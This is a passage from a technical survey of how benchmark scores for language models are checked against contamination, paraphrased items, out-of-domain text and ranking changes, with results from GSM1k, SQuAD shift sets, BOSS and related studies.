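They also looked for signs of memorisation by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of GSM8K's test problems. Models that assigned it a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One of the models with the largest drops assigned the text a rather low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8K problems, assigned it a high probability and had almost no drop. Zhang and colleagues conclude that contamination is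 probably only part of the cause. Developers may also have trained models on very similar problems, or kept whichever version scored best on GSM8K.

Haimes, Wenner and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmark Inflation*, did the same for part of TruthfulQA, a benchmark about false things that people commonly believe. They call their new set a retro-holdout, because it is meant to serve as the secret test set that the benchmark's creators never kept. They based each new question on a randomly chosen old one and kept revising until the set passed four tests:

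- Models trained before TruthfulQA existed do about equally well on both sets.
- The questions in the new set resemble each other in meaning about as much as the old ones do.
- A BERT classifier trained to tell the sets apart does no better than chance. It scored 53.7%.
- People can't tell them apart either. Shown two old questions and a new one, they picked out the new one 31.3% of the time, and chance is 33.3%.

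Some of the 20 models they tested scored up to 16 points higher on the public questions. This table compares the two projects.

| | GSM1k | TruthfulQA retro-holdout |
|---|---|---|
| Ability tested | Arithmetic word problems | Avoiding common misconceptions |
| Can people spot the new item? | 21.8% (chance is 20%) | 31.3% (chance is 33.3%) |
| Can a classifier? | Slightly, on 50 published items | Not detectably |
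| Largest drop | 8 points | 16 points |
| GPT-4 | Little or no drop | 11.1 points |
| Mistral 7B | Clear drop | 8.5 points |

GPT-4's two results may differ because a model can solve an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but needs stored knowledge to tell whether a popular belief is false. If so, contamination inflates scores most on tests of knowledge.

The matching is open to doubt in both cases. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that memorisation could explain a gap in scores between GSM8K and GSM1k, but so could imperfect matching or a kind of difficulty that nobody matched. It recommends first checking whether a classifier can tell the two sets apart. Haimes and colleagues had already tried this on the 50 GSM1k problems published at the time, and their classifier did slightly better than chance, though 50 problems may not represent the whole set.

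Their own set has a weakness too. It passes each of the four tests if no difference is detected, so an imprecise test is easy to pass. On the difficulty test, one of the older models had a gap of −3.3 points with a margin of ±8, so the real difference could be several points. The older models are also weak. Haimes and colleagues compare this problem to giving a young child two mathematics exams, where the child may get the same mark on both even though one includes university questions. TruthfulQA's creators also got to choose from the famous misconceptions first. If the new ones are more obscure, recent models would do worse on them even without having seen the old questions.

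ConStat roughly replicated Mistral 7B's drop on GSM1k, finding a similar excess on GSM8K relative to new problems that GPT-4 Turbo wrote. Phi-2 also dropped on GSM1k, but ConStat's comparison with new problems showed no significant excess.

There seem to be no published GSM1k results for the frontier models of 2026. New results would be harder to interpret because Zhang and colleagues promised to release the whole set by June 2025, so newer models may have trained on it. The TruthfulQA set has the same problem because parts of it went online in January 2024. Haimes and colleagues endorse its use only for models whose training data ends before then.

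### Contamination that a paraphrase test misses

New items are worth writing because a model can memorize a question's content as well as its wording. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama 2 models on reworded test items and then tested them on the originals.

| Model and benchmark | Before training | After training on reworded items |
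|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, MMLU | 45.3% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B, MMLU | 54.8% | 89.9% |
| Llama 2 7B, GSM8K | 14.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 2 13B, GSM8K | 28.7% | 95.3% |

For the MMLU figures in the table, only the questions were reworded. When the answer options were reworded too, the 7B model still scored 82.0%. Even when it was trained on questions and options in Chinese, it scored 74.3%.

The models had therefore memorised something that survives a change of wording. Such a model would probably do about as well on paraphrased questions as on the originals, so a tester would see a small drop and wrongly conclude that the score was sound. More than 40 of Llama 2 7B's 88.5 points on MMLU came from training on the answers. Yang and colleagues had also chosen rewordings that a search for matching text would not find.

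Yang and colleagues trained their MMLU models on the reworded items 16 times, far more often than would happen by accident. But Dekoninck and colleagues found that the rewording test can also miss contamination after lighter exposure. Among the models they contaminated with GSM8K, those the test missed had mostly trained on reworded problems or had seen the problems only once, which they consider the more realistic cases. Where the test did detect contamination, the excess measured with new problems was on average 2.3 times as large as the excess measured with reworded ones, so rewording revealed less than half of the inflation.

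Even new items of the same kind may be too similar to the originals to reveal contamination. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models on semantic duplicates, which match a test item in content but not in wording, at about the rate found in real training data. Scores rose on the duplicated items and on other items from the same benchmark, but not on related benchmarks. A model with this advantage would do as well on a matched set such as GSM1k as on the original benchmark, so its score would not drop. Only a different benchmark for the same ability would expose the advantage, but a drop there could also come from other differences, such as MathQA's answer format.

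### Inoculation: training on a few stress items

When researchers can train a model further, they can also investigate a drop by trying to cure it. Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019), in *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, take a model that does well on a benchmark and badly on a stress set, train it on a small number of stress items, and test it again on unseen items from both sets. They describe three outcomes:

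1. **The gap closes**, and the original score stays high. The benchmark's training data probably lacked such items, and the model had no trouble learning to handle them.
2. **Neither score changes.** The stress set has probably found something that this type of model can't easily learn.
3. **The original score falls**, whatever happens on the stress set. The two sets pull the model in different directions, perhaps because one of them contains its own give-away patterns.

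They applied this to five stress sets made from MNLI and to AddSent's distracting sentences for SQuAD. The NLI models were ESIM and the older decomposable attention model.

| Stress set | What it changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Adds "and true is true" to the hypothesis | 1 |
| Negation | Adds "and false is not true" to the hypothesis | 1 |
| Spelling errors | Misspells words | 2 |
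| Length mismatch | Adds "and true is true" to the premise five times | 2 |
| Numerical reasoning | Uses new pairs about quantities | 3 |
| AddSent | Adds a distracting sentence to the passage | 3 |

On the first two sets, 100 items were enough for ESIM to close more than 90% of the gap. That is less than 0.03% of MNLI's training data, so a lack of ability can't have caused the original failure. But the model may have learned only to ignore one meaningless phrase. After similar training, BERT scored almost perfectly on HANS but failed on other sentences with high overlap, so closing the gap doesn't prove that the underlying weakness is fixed.

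The numerical result shows how the third outcome can expose a bad stress set. ESIM closed the whole gap after training on 100 items, which are too few to teach a model to reason about quantities. It had instead replaced the shortcuts it learned from MNLI with ones that worked on the stress set. Liu and colleagues found that three simple rules answered over 80% of the stress items correctly. For instance, 35% of the hypotheses contained "more than" or "less than", and the correct answer for 95% of those was neutral.

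*Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021) describes a similar trade-off with RoBERTa on a benchmark of inferences from tables. Training on 100 to 300 edited items raised scores on the edited test items and lowered them on the original test sets. *Improving QA Model Performance with Cartographic Inoculation* (2024) also notes that inoculated models may overfit to quirks of the stress set.

Inoculation can't replace checking the stated answers. If rewriting has made some answers wrong at random, the model can't learn a consistent pattern from them, so the gap remains and looks like a weakness in the model. If the answers are wrong in a consistent way, the model can learn the errors and do worse on the original items, which looks like the third outcome. Inoculation is also uninformative when nearly all the items in the stress set have the same answer, because the model learns to give that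 answer.

The method also provides little evidence about contamination, and outsiders can't always train a commercial model. It can still be useful for large language models. For example, training Llama 3 8B on "none of the above" questions led to roughly the first outcome.

### Variation between training runs

When researchers train a model themselves, random variation between training runs may also cause a drop. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained the same BERT model on MNLI 100 times. The runs differed only in the order of the training items and the random starting values of the small final layer that chooses the label.

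All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on MNLI, and any two of them gave the same label to 93.1% of the items on average. But on the HANS items where the lexical overlap rule gives the wrong answer, scores ranged from 5% to 55%. On the simplest of these, which only swap the subject and object, they ranged from 0% to 66.2%. There are 1,000 items of each type, so the choice of items can't account for such a range. Scores varied much less on the other main categories of HANS.

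Although all the runs had the same training data and benchmark score, only some had therefore learned to pay some attention to who did what to whom. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) cites later work which found that the better and worse runs were separate kinds of solution, with training having settled in different regions of the model's possible parameter values.

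A single training run isn't enough to identify the cause of a drop. If one run of BERT scores 0% on swapped sentences, another might score 66%, so the first score doesn't show that BERT can't learn word order from MNLI. Two research groups that each train a system once could also disagree about which is more robust when the systems are equally good. Choosing the run with the best MNLI score wouldn't help much, because the runs' MNLI scores hardly differ. The remedy is to train each system several times and report the whole range of stress-set scores.

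Differences between runs can also be smaller than they look. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each on MRPC, a paraphrase-recognition task. For the smaller model, the error rate on the test set had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but the estimate for an unlimited supply of test items was 0.21. Most of the apparent difference between its runs was luck with those particular items. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so its runs did differ in quality.

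Nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can retrain one to see how much its robustness depends on chance. A stress test is still valid evidence about the version people use, but it is weaker evidence about the training method.

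## Testing on text from other sources

A rewrite changes one thing about a test item, so it can test one explanation for a high score, but the text people give a system in practice usually differs from the benchmark in many ways. For example, a company might train a question-answering system on Wikipedia passages and then use it on product reviews, which cover different topics and have looser grammar and more slang. An out-of-domain test measures the combined effect of these differences by running the system on naturally occurring text from a different source.

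The result is harder to explain than a drop on a single kind of rewrite. Suppose a system does worse on NewsQA, a set of questions about CNN articles, than on SQuAD. The news text may be to blame, but NewsQA's makers also collected their questions differently, and people's scores on the two sets differ by 10 points. A careful test keeps everything except the text the same:

1. **Choose the sources.** Pick text that the system might meet in use, and add fresh text from the benchmark's original source as a control.
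2. **Match the annotation procedure.** Hire similar workers, give them the original instructions and use passages of similar length.
3. **Measure human accuracy** on the original set and on each new one.
4. **Compare.** Run the same systems on every set, then set their drops beside the human drops and the drop on the control.

### Four new test sets for SQuAD

Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) followed these steps for SQuAD in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. Their control set uses 48 Wikipedia articles from the same list of 10,000 that SQuAD's makers drew from, in the versions online when SQuAD came out in 2016. The other three sets use New York Times articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products.

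The passages were matched in length to SQuAD's, and workers had the same interface, instructions, time per task and hourly rate, adjusted for inflation. In one newspaper passage, a writer recalls that his family was small for the neighbourhood but could almost have made up a baseball team. The question is "The author believes his family could fill a team of which sport?"

They then ran more than 100 systems from SQuAD's public leaderboard, exactly as submitted. For the human baseline, graduate students and postdocs on the team each practised on 500 training questions to learn how long SQuAD's answers usually are. As a group, they then answered about 1,000 questions from each set. They averaged 95.1 F1 on SQuAD, the same as XLNet, the best system. The table gives the drop from SQuAD in F1 points.

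| New test set | Questions | Average drop, all systems | Drop, BERT-Large | Drop, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 7,938 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| New York Times | 10,065 | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| Reddit | 9,803 | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 |
| Amazon | 9,885 | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 |

Systems lost about 16 points more on Amazon reviews than on fresh Wikipedia text, while people lost only 0.3 points more. Bad questions or wrong reference answers would have lowered people's scores too, so they can't explain much of the systems' drop. The researchers answered the questions themselves, which makes the human baseline unusually careful.

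Miller and colleagues could not find out what made the Reddit and Amazon questions hard. They labelled 192 questions from each set by hand and found that about 20% of the Reddit and Amazon questions required world knowledge to connect the question's wording with the passage, compared with 8% in SQuAD. They then recalculated the systems' average SQuAD scores using the mix of question types in the Reddit and Amazon sets. This explained virtually none of the drop in scores, so the systems must have done worse on questions of the same type. Differences in answer types and sentence structure explained only a little more.

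### What fresh Wikipedia text shows about test reuse

By 2020, researchers had been submitting systems to the same SQuAD test for almost four years. The test answers were secret, but researchers could see their scores and keep the version that did best. Some of those versions might have scored highest only because they happened to suit the test questions. This is called adaptive overfitting, and it would inflate scores even if no system had been trained on the test items.

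It does not appear to have happened on a large scale, because the best systems' scores on the fresh Wikipedia set kept rising with their SQuAD scores. Each extra point on SQuAD went with an extra 0.92 points on the fresh set, and a straight line fitted the scores almost perfectly (*R*² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit).

A slope below 1 means that the gap grows as scores rise. It grew from 0.7 points for an early system, AllenNLP's version of BiDAF, to 2.7 for XLNet, as overfitting would predict. But people, who had not been tuned to the SQuAD test, also lost 2.7 points on these questions. Slightly harder questions or a few wrong answers would be enough to produce the gap.

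Miller and colleagues also compared scores on the secret test set with scores on SQuAD's development set, whose answers are public. The three systems that stood out from the rest had all trained on the development set. The reassuring finding about test-set reuse therefore doesn't apply to systems trained on the test items. Matched new sets such as GSM1k are the better check for those systems.

### How a large drop can leave the ranking alone

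Systems with higher SQuAD scores lost fewer points on Amazon reviews, and the drop shrank roughly steadily as the SQuAD score rose. AllenNLP's BiDAF lost 21.0 points, while BERT-Large, which had a much higher SQuAD score, lost 11.9. Across all the systems, each extra point on SQuAD went with 1.36 extra points on Amazon. A drop that shrinks steadily in this way leaves the ranking unchanged, as would a uniform drop of 17 points.

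Miller and colleagues list seven systems from different parts of the SQuAD ranking. On Amazon reviews, six of them moved by two places or fewer, and XLNet fell from first to fifth. The SQuAD ranking was therefore still a decent guide to which system to choose for product reviews, though SQuAD scores predicted poorly how often that system would be right.

### Effective robustness

Better systems tend to have smaller drops here, so the size of a drop reflects both how good a system is in general and how well it copes with new text. Effective robustness separates the two. It is a model's out-of-domain accuracy minus the accuracy that a line fitted across many models predicts from its in-domain accuracy. Taori and colleagues proposed it in 2020 for image classifiers. ConStat similarly measures contamination by comparing a model against a trend set by other models.

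The SQuAD results can serve as an example, with F1 in place of accuracy. A line fitted to five of the seven listed systems, leaving out XLNet and its variant XLNet-123, is:

predicted Amazon score = 1.636 × SQuAD score − 70.76

XLNet scored 95.1 on SQuAD, so its predicted Amazon score is 1.636 × 95.1 − 70.76 = 84.8. It actually scored 81.7, for an effective robustness of 81.7 − 84.8 = −3.1 points.

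| System | SQuAD | Amazon | Drop | Predicted Amazon score | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenNLP BiDAF | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 | 55.5 | +0.7 |
| BERT-Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 | 80.9 | −0.1 |
| XLNet-123 | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 | 84.8 | −3.1 |

BiDAF has by far the largest drop, but it does about as well on Amazon reviews as its SQuAD score predicts. XLNet does worse than predicted, even though its drop is much smaller.

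Small values of effective robustness depend on how the line is fitted. The line that Miller and colleagues fitted to all their systems is less steep and would give different values. Researchers often convert each accuracy *p* to ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) before fitting, because the relationship is usually straighter on that scale. With this conversion, XLNet-123 falls almost exactly on the line and XLNet falls nearly five points below it. XLNet's result is about four points worse than XLNet-123's with either method, so that difference is more trustworthy than the +1.2.

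The method also assumes a linear relationship, across models, between accuracy on the original source and accuracy on the new one. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports this relationship for many natural changes of source, but not all.

### Why prompted models look more robust

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, measured effective robustness for more than 350 models, with SQuAD as the in-domain set and 15 other question-answering sets as the new sources. Most of the models were fine-tuned, meaning they were trained further on SQuAD examples, and their scores closely followed one line. A model's size and general design had little effect on its distance from that line, and two training methods meant to improve robustness had no noticeable effect.

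The main exceptions were models that answered from a prompt with a few worked examples or none. They did better on the other 15 sets than fine-tuned models with the same SQuAD score. But the best fine-tuned model scored about the same on those sets as the best model prompted with examples, and more than 10 points higher on SQuAD, so there was no reason to prefer the prompted model for use on new text.

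Part of the prompted models' advantage may come from the measure itself. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (Shi, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared image classifiers trained on ImageNet with others trained on YFCC. Each group looked more robust when the in-domain test came from the other group's training collection. A model tends to score lower on an in-domain test that doesn't match its training data, so the line predicts a low out-of-domain score, which the model then beats.

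To correct for this, Shi and colleagues predict the out-of-domain score from two in-domain tests, one for each body of training data. In another of their comparisons, this reduced the average effective robustness of ImageNet models from 3.9 points to 0.6. A prompted language model that has never trained on SQuAD's examples is much like a YFCC model tested on ImageNet. Its effective robustness may be high only because it lacks the extra points that fine-tuned models gain from learning patterns specific to SQuAD.

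Awadalla and colleagues' other results fit this reading. As they gave GPT models more SQuAD examples, from 16 up to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) similarly report that effective robustness appears during fine-tuning and is gone by the end.

### What pretraining changed

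Pretraining is BERT's training on general text before it trains on a task. In *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) compared pretrained models with older ones on seven datasets. On a test of judging how similar two sentences are, an LSTM, an older kind of neural network, lost over 35% of its score when the type of text changed, while the score of RoBERTa, a pretrained model, rose slightly.

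A BERT model trained only on MNLI's telephone conversations scored 81.4% on telephone conversations, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversations. The similar scores are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because the writing habits of MNLI's workers carry over from one genre to another.

Larger versions of BERT did not lose less performance than smaller ones on text from other sources. RoBERTa lost less than BERT-Large, and one of the main differences between the two is that RoBERTa was pretrained on more text. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as a sign that more varied pretraining data helps. But the two models also differ in other ways, and the researchers leave the cause open.

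### GLUE-X and the human drop

*GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extended the comparison to eight of GLUE's tasks, with 15 test sets from other sources. Its models, fine-tuned on GLUE's training data, scored on average 20% lower on these sets than on GLUE's own. The best model, ELECTRA-large, fell from 89.2 to 74.6.

Human scores also fell, from 87.1 to 80.1. The annotators had seen only instructions and a few examples from the original dataset, which put them in roughly the same position as the models. Their 7-point drop is more than twice the largest human drop in the SQuAD experiment. Yang and colleagues mostly reused existing datasets, whose makers had different rules for things like what counts as a paraphrase, so some of the models' 15-point drop probably comes from those differences in rules rather than from the text. One of the 15 sets, HANS, isn't naturally occurring text.

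The results were also uneven across tasks. ELECTRA-large was 5.5 points behind people on average over the eight tasks, but nearly half of that gap came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. It was slightly ahead of people on film and product reviews.

### BOSS: choosing the sources that hurt most

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, objected that researchers often picked new test sets because they were popular, and that many were too similar to the training data. Their benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks with one training set and three new test sets each. They selected the datasets by three rules:

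1. The training set should be large and varied, so that a model can learn the task from it.
2. The test sets should come from different kinds of source and have low similarity to the training set. They measured similarity by averaging the embeddings of all the texts in each dataset and comparing the averages.
3. Among the remaining candidates from each source, they preferred the one on which a model trained on the training set lost the most.

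For sentiment analysis, BOSS uses Amazon reviews as training data because they cover 29 kinds of product. A T5 model trained on them scored 90.9% on new Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and 89.3% on Yelp reviews. It scored lower on the three other test sets, which are the ones included in BOSS: 75.2% on SST, another set of film reviews; 49.9% on tweets; and 47.4% on DynaSent, whose writers had tried to fool a model.

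This makes BOSS a demanding test, but its average drop says little about what would happen on a typical new source. A tester who had happened to choose IMDb and Yelp would have concluded that the same T5 model was robust. (IMDb is also easier in one respect, because its reviews are only positive or negative, with no neutral ones.)

Yuan and colleagues also compared fine-tuned models with prompted ones. These are the scores for T5 and for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which received instructions but no worked examples.

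| Task | Test set | T5, fine-tuned | GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon (T5's training source) | 90.9 | 85.6 |
| | DynaSent | 47.4 | 74.5 |
| | SemEval (tweets) | 49.9 | 68.3 |
| | SST (film reviews) | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| NLI | MNLI (T5's training source) | 89.4 | 68.8 |
| | ANLI | 36.2 | 46.8 |
| | ContractNLI (contracts) | 37.1 | 50.8 |
| | WANLI (written by GPT-3) | 63.3 | 49.0 |
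| Reading comprehension | SQuAD (T5's training source) | 93.1 | 81.2 |
| | AdversarialQA | 51.2 | 50.5 |
| | NewsQA | 63.8 | 47.7 |
| | SearchQA (quiz questions) | 37.5 | 64.4 |

T5 won on all three of its training sources, and GPT-3.5 Turbo won on six of the nine new sets. Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning is better with plenty of training data from the same source as the test text, and prompting is better for unfamiliar text.

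The comparison on new sets is biased towards the prompted model, though. The third rule favours datasets on which a fine-tuned model did badly, so T5 was bound to look poor on them, while nobody selected the datasets for GPT-3.5 Turbo's failures. ANLI's first round is unfair to BERT for the same reason. The win on MNLI is the more reliable half of the conclusion because selection played no part in it.

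BOSS also includes an example of a nonlinear relationship. When Yuan and colleagues varied the size and training of their models, accuracy on ANLI fell and then rose as accuracy on MNLI increased. They attribute this to models first learning shortcuts such as word overlap, which lead to wrong answers on ANLI, and only later learning more of the task itself. The V shape is faint, though, because the ANLI scores in that experiment were all between about 28% and 38%, and guessing gives 33%.

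### One new source does not predict another

A model that does well on one out-of-domain test may do poorly on another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained models from the OPT and OLMo2 families on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other NLI sets, with two possible answers per item. After training on SNLI, OPT 30B scored 76.8% on SciTail, a set based on science questions, and 49.7% on PAWS, whose sentence pairs share most of their words. OLMo2 32B scored 60.7% and 69.6% on the same two sets. A tester who used only one of these sets could call either model more robust, depending on the set.

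They also checked whether a model that does unusually well on one new test set tends to do unusually well on another. At many points during training, they predicted each out-of-domain score from the in-domain score and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. This difference is effective robustness, applied to a single model over time. For each pair of test sets, they then calculated the correlation between these differences. Some pairs had a strong positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, with no clear pattern by model size or training data.

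Some of that disorder must be noise, because OPT models stayed close to 50%, the level of guessing, on several of the sets, and when a model is only guessing, its score varies by chance. Even without the correlations, the scores on SciTail and PAWS support the conclusion that one new source isn't enough.

*Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI* (2025) reports that commercial language models, too, scored higher on the training source after fine-tuning but much lower on other sources. It also found recent GPT-type models to be substantially more robust than BERT-type models. The largest models Boglioni and colleagues tested have about 30 billion parameters, so their experiment doesn't show whether the unevenness persists in the frontier models of 2026.

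### When the new source shares the old shortcut

Testing on text from a new source rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working on that text. In *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025) tested whether the new sources usually used for SQuAD models rule out shortcuts. They studied five known shortcuts in ten SQuAD-trained models from the BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA, DeBERTa and T5 families. One shortcut is to pick an answer close to words from the question, which AddSent's distracting sentences also exploit. Another is to pick the first name of the right type, such as the first person mentioned when the question begins with "Who".

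For each shortcut, they split SQuAD's own held-out questions into those the shortcut solves and those it doesn't, and measured how much of its accuracy each model lost on the second group. They ranked the models by average loss over the five shortcuts and compared this ranking with the ranking on each out-of-domain set using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated.

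| Test set used to rank the models | Agreement with the ranking by shortcut reliance (τ) |
|---|---|
| TriviaQA | about 0.8 |
| AdversarialQA | about 0.8 |
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD's own held-out questions | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| Natural Questions | 0.09 |

Scores on Natural Questions and SearchQA barely helped identify the models that rely least on shortcuts. T5-Large had the highest score on Natural Questions and on NewsQA, but it lost 4.7% of its accuracy on average when a shortcut failed, compared with 3.6% for ELECTRA-Large.

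The good results at the top of the table are only slightly better than SQuAD's 0.70. With ten models there are 45 pairs to put in order, and the difference between 0.70 and 0.8 amounts to two or three pairs. Better models tend to score higher on all tests and to rely less on shortcuts, so most of the agreement may reflect general quality. On this evidence, an out-of-domain test adds little to what the ordinary SQuAD score already shows about these shortcuts.

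Štefánik and colleagues then trained RoBERTa-Large separately on each of the other datasets and measured how much it relied on the same five shortcuts. The average loss was 3.2% after training on SQuAD, between 2.8% and 3.2% for AdversarialQA, NewsQA and Natural Questions, and about 15% to 16% for TriviaQA and SearchQA. A model can't learn a shortcut from data where the shortcut doesn't work, so the datasets must share at least some of these patterns. The exact figures are less certain, because the researchers measured all the losses on SQuAD questions, which were unfamiliar to most of the retrained models.

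A model that picks names near the question's words in the passage may score well on both SQuAD and a new source by using that shortcut. In that case, a small drop in score between the two is not evidence that the model reads the passage properly. A good out-of-domain result therefore can't replace a stress set aimed at a specific shortcut.

### What "out of domain" means for a large language model

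Amazon reviews are clearly a new source for a system trained only on SQuAD, but a large language model's training data may include millions of them. Yang and colleagues noted in 2022 that it was unclear how to define "out-of-domain" for models whose training text is secret. A year later, Yuan and colleagues went further, writing that the only certain difference between a test set and such a model's training data is one of time. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test sets are out of domain for the models it covers.

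The term "out-of-domain" can still describe the test accurately if it means outside the benchmark's source, rather than outside everything the model was trained on. If a language model scores 90% on questions about Wikipedia and 78% on matched questions about product reviews, people who work with reviews should expect the lower figure, whatever the model was trained on. But the tester can't claim that the 78% shows how the model handles unfamiliar text. A high score on reviews could also come from either a general skill or training on many reviews.

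The simplest way researchers have tried to establish that text is unfamiliar to a model is to use text published after the model's training data ends. This rules out memorised items if the stated date is right, but new text can still be of a familiar kind. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) found signs of this in models that forecast series of numbers, such as traffic to Wikipedia pages. The models seemed to do slightly better on later data from a source that their training data had included. The study covers only one such source and no language tasks.

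Another way is to search the training data, where it is public. Boglioni and colleagues considered this for OLMo2 but found the data too large to search with their resources. Two indirect tests for memorisation were mostly inconclusive, although they suggested that the models had not memorised the test sets outright.

*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, measures how much its test material overlaps with the training data of open models. For closed models, it has to rely on a drop in performance as evidence that the material is out of domain. That reasoning is circular if the test is meant to measure how much performance drops on out-of-domain material, because if a robust model did well on such material, the material would appear to be in-domain.

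*At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) avoids the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories written by another model, which should contain practically no typing errors. Stories with typing errors are then certain to be new to the small model. This gives a clean experiment, but nobody outside the companies that build frontier models can do the same with a frontier model.

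## Deciding whether the ranking still stands

People draw three conclusions from a benchmark result, and a stress test can overturn one without affecting the others. XLNet, for example, had the best score on SQuAD and matched human performance. A reader could conclude that it would score about as well on similar questions, that it was better than other systems, and that it could read a short passage as well as a person. On Amazon reviews, XLNet's score fell 13 points and people's fell three, so XLNet neither kept its score nor matched people. The systems stayed in mostly the same order, though XLNet lost first place.

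Each conclusion needs its own comparison.

| Conclusion | What to compare | What counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| "This model gets 90% right" | The model's scores on the original and new items | A drop that noise, bad items and added difficulty can't explain |
| "Model A is better than model B" | The gap between the two models on each set | The gap closes or reverses |
| "Models have solved this task" | Model and human scores on the same new items | People do well where the models fail |

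### Why scores can fall while the order stays the same

Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference about ability, and that evaluators should state the assumptions behind it. They split a model's result on one question into parts:

*φ* = *θ* + *s* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the model's underlying ability to answer the question, *s* is the shift due to its wording, and *ε* is random error. Random error averages out over many questions, but the wording shifts may not, because the same people usually write all of a benchmark's questions in much the same style. Jo and Wilson assume that the shifts would average zero over all the natural ways of asking a question, so a good estimate of ability requires several wordings of each question.

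The same reasoning applies to rankings. The gap between models 1 and 2 is:

(*θ*₁ − *θ*₂) + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) + noise

If rewording lowers every model's score by five points, the gaps between models stay the same. The ranking may change when rewritten or out-of-domain items affect some models' scores more than others.

Lunardi and colleagues tested this on 34 models from 2024 or earlier, ranging from BLOOM 560M to Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and Mistral Large. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, HellaSwag, ARC-Challenge, OpenBookQA, RACE and SciQ. The answer options and their order stayed the same.

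Averaged over the models, 15% to 30% of questions received more than one answer across the six wordings. This probably understates the problem, because six of the models may have picked the same option number every time. That would explain why they scored about 24% overall, with nearly identical scores on each benchmark. If those six never changed an answer, the average for the other 28 would be about 18% to 36%. The six models may also explain a result that puzzled Lunardi and colleagues. Among models with up to 15 billion parameters, the more consistent ones were less accurate (a correlation of −0.51), while among larger models the more consistent ones were more accurate (0.79).

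To see how wording affected accuracy, the researchers simulated 1,000 versions of each test, choosing one of the six wordings at random for every question. On MMLU, 28 models did better on the original wording than on these mixtures, five did about the same and one did worse. The six exceptions may be the same six models that scored at guessing level, in which case every model that could do the task lost points. The losses were moderate, with average accuracy over all models and benchmarks at about 58% on the original questions and 54% on the paraphrases, though the two averages may not cover exactly the same questions.

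The order of the models hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the original order was above 0.9 on every benchmark. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are a reasonable guide to which model is better but overstate how good the models are.

The conclusion about scores is weaker than the one about order, because the paraphrases may contain mistakes. The researchers point out, as evidence of quality, that models gave more distinct answers as wordings were added, and that the first and fifth paraphrases were equally difficult on average. Both would also be true if a steady share of the paraphrases were faulty. The researchers also told GPT-4o mini to complete any sentence fragment "in a natural way", which looks risky for HellaSwag, where a model must choose which of four endings continues the start of a text. If GPT-4o mini completed the start, there could be nothing left for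 the endings to continue.

The false-drop formula implies that about 13% of the paraphrases would have to be unanswerable to explain the whole loss. Lunardi and colleagues call for manual checks. Faulty paraphrases are less likely to distort the ranking, since every model gets the same ones. Strong models lose more points on them, which narrows the gaps between models but doesn't usually reverse their order.

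Older benchmarks tended to have more models that did worse on the paraphrases, and the researchers suggest that models may have seen those benchmarks in training. But the correlation with release date was only −0.33. With six benchmarks, it would have to be beyond about ±0.81 to be statistically significant, so the link to age is still a hypothesis worth testing.

### What a rank correlation can hide

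The rank correlation in that study is Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings one pair of models at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

It ranges from 1 for identical rankings to −1 for reversed ones. Here are four invented models.

| Model | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 84% |
| B | 90% | 86% |
| C | 70% | 61% |
| D | 40% | 36% |

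Four models make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order and one, A and B, swaps, so τ = (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

If we add 30 weaker models that all stay in order below D, only one of the 561 pairs has swapped and τ rises to 0.996, but a different model still ranks first. Kendall's τ weights every pair equally, and when models vary widely in ability, most pairs compare a good model with a poor one, an order that no sensible rewrite of the test items would reverse.

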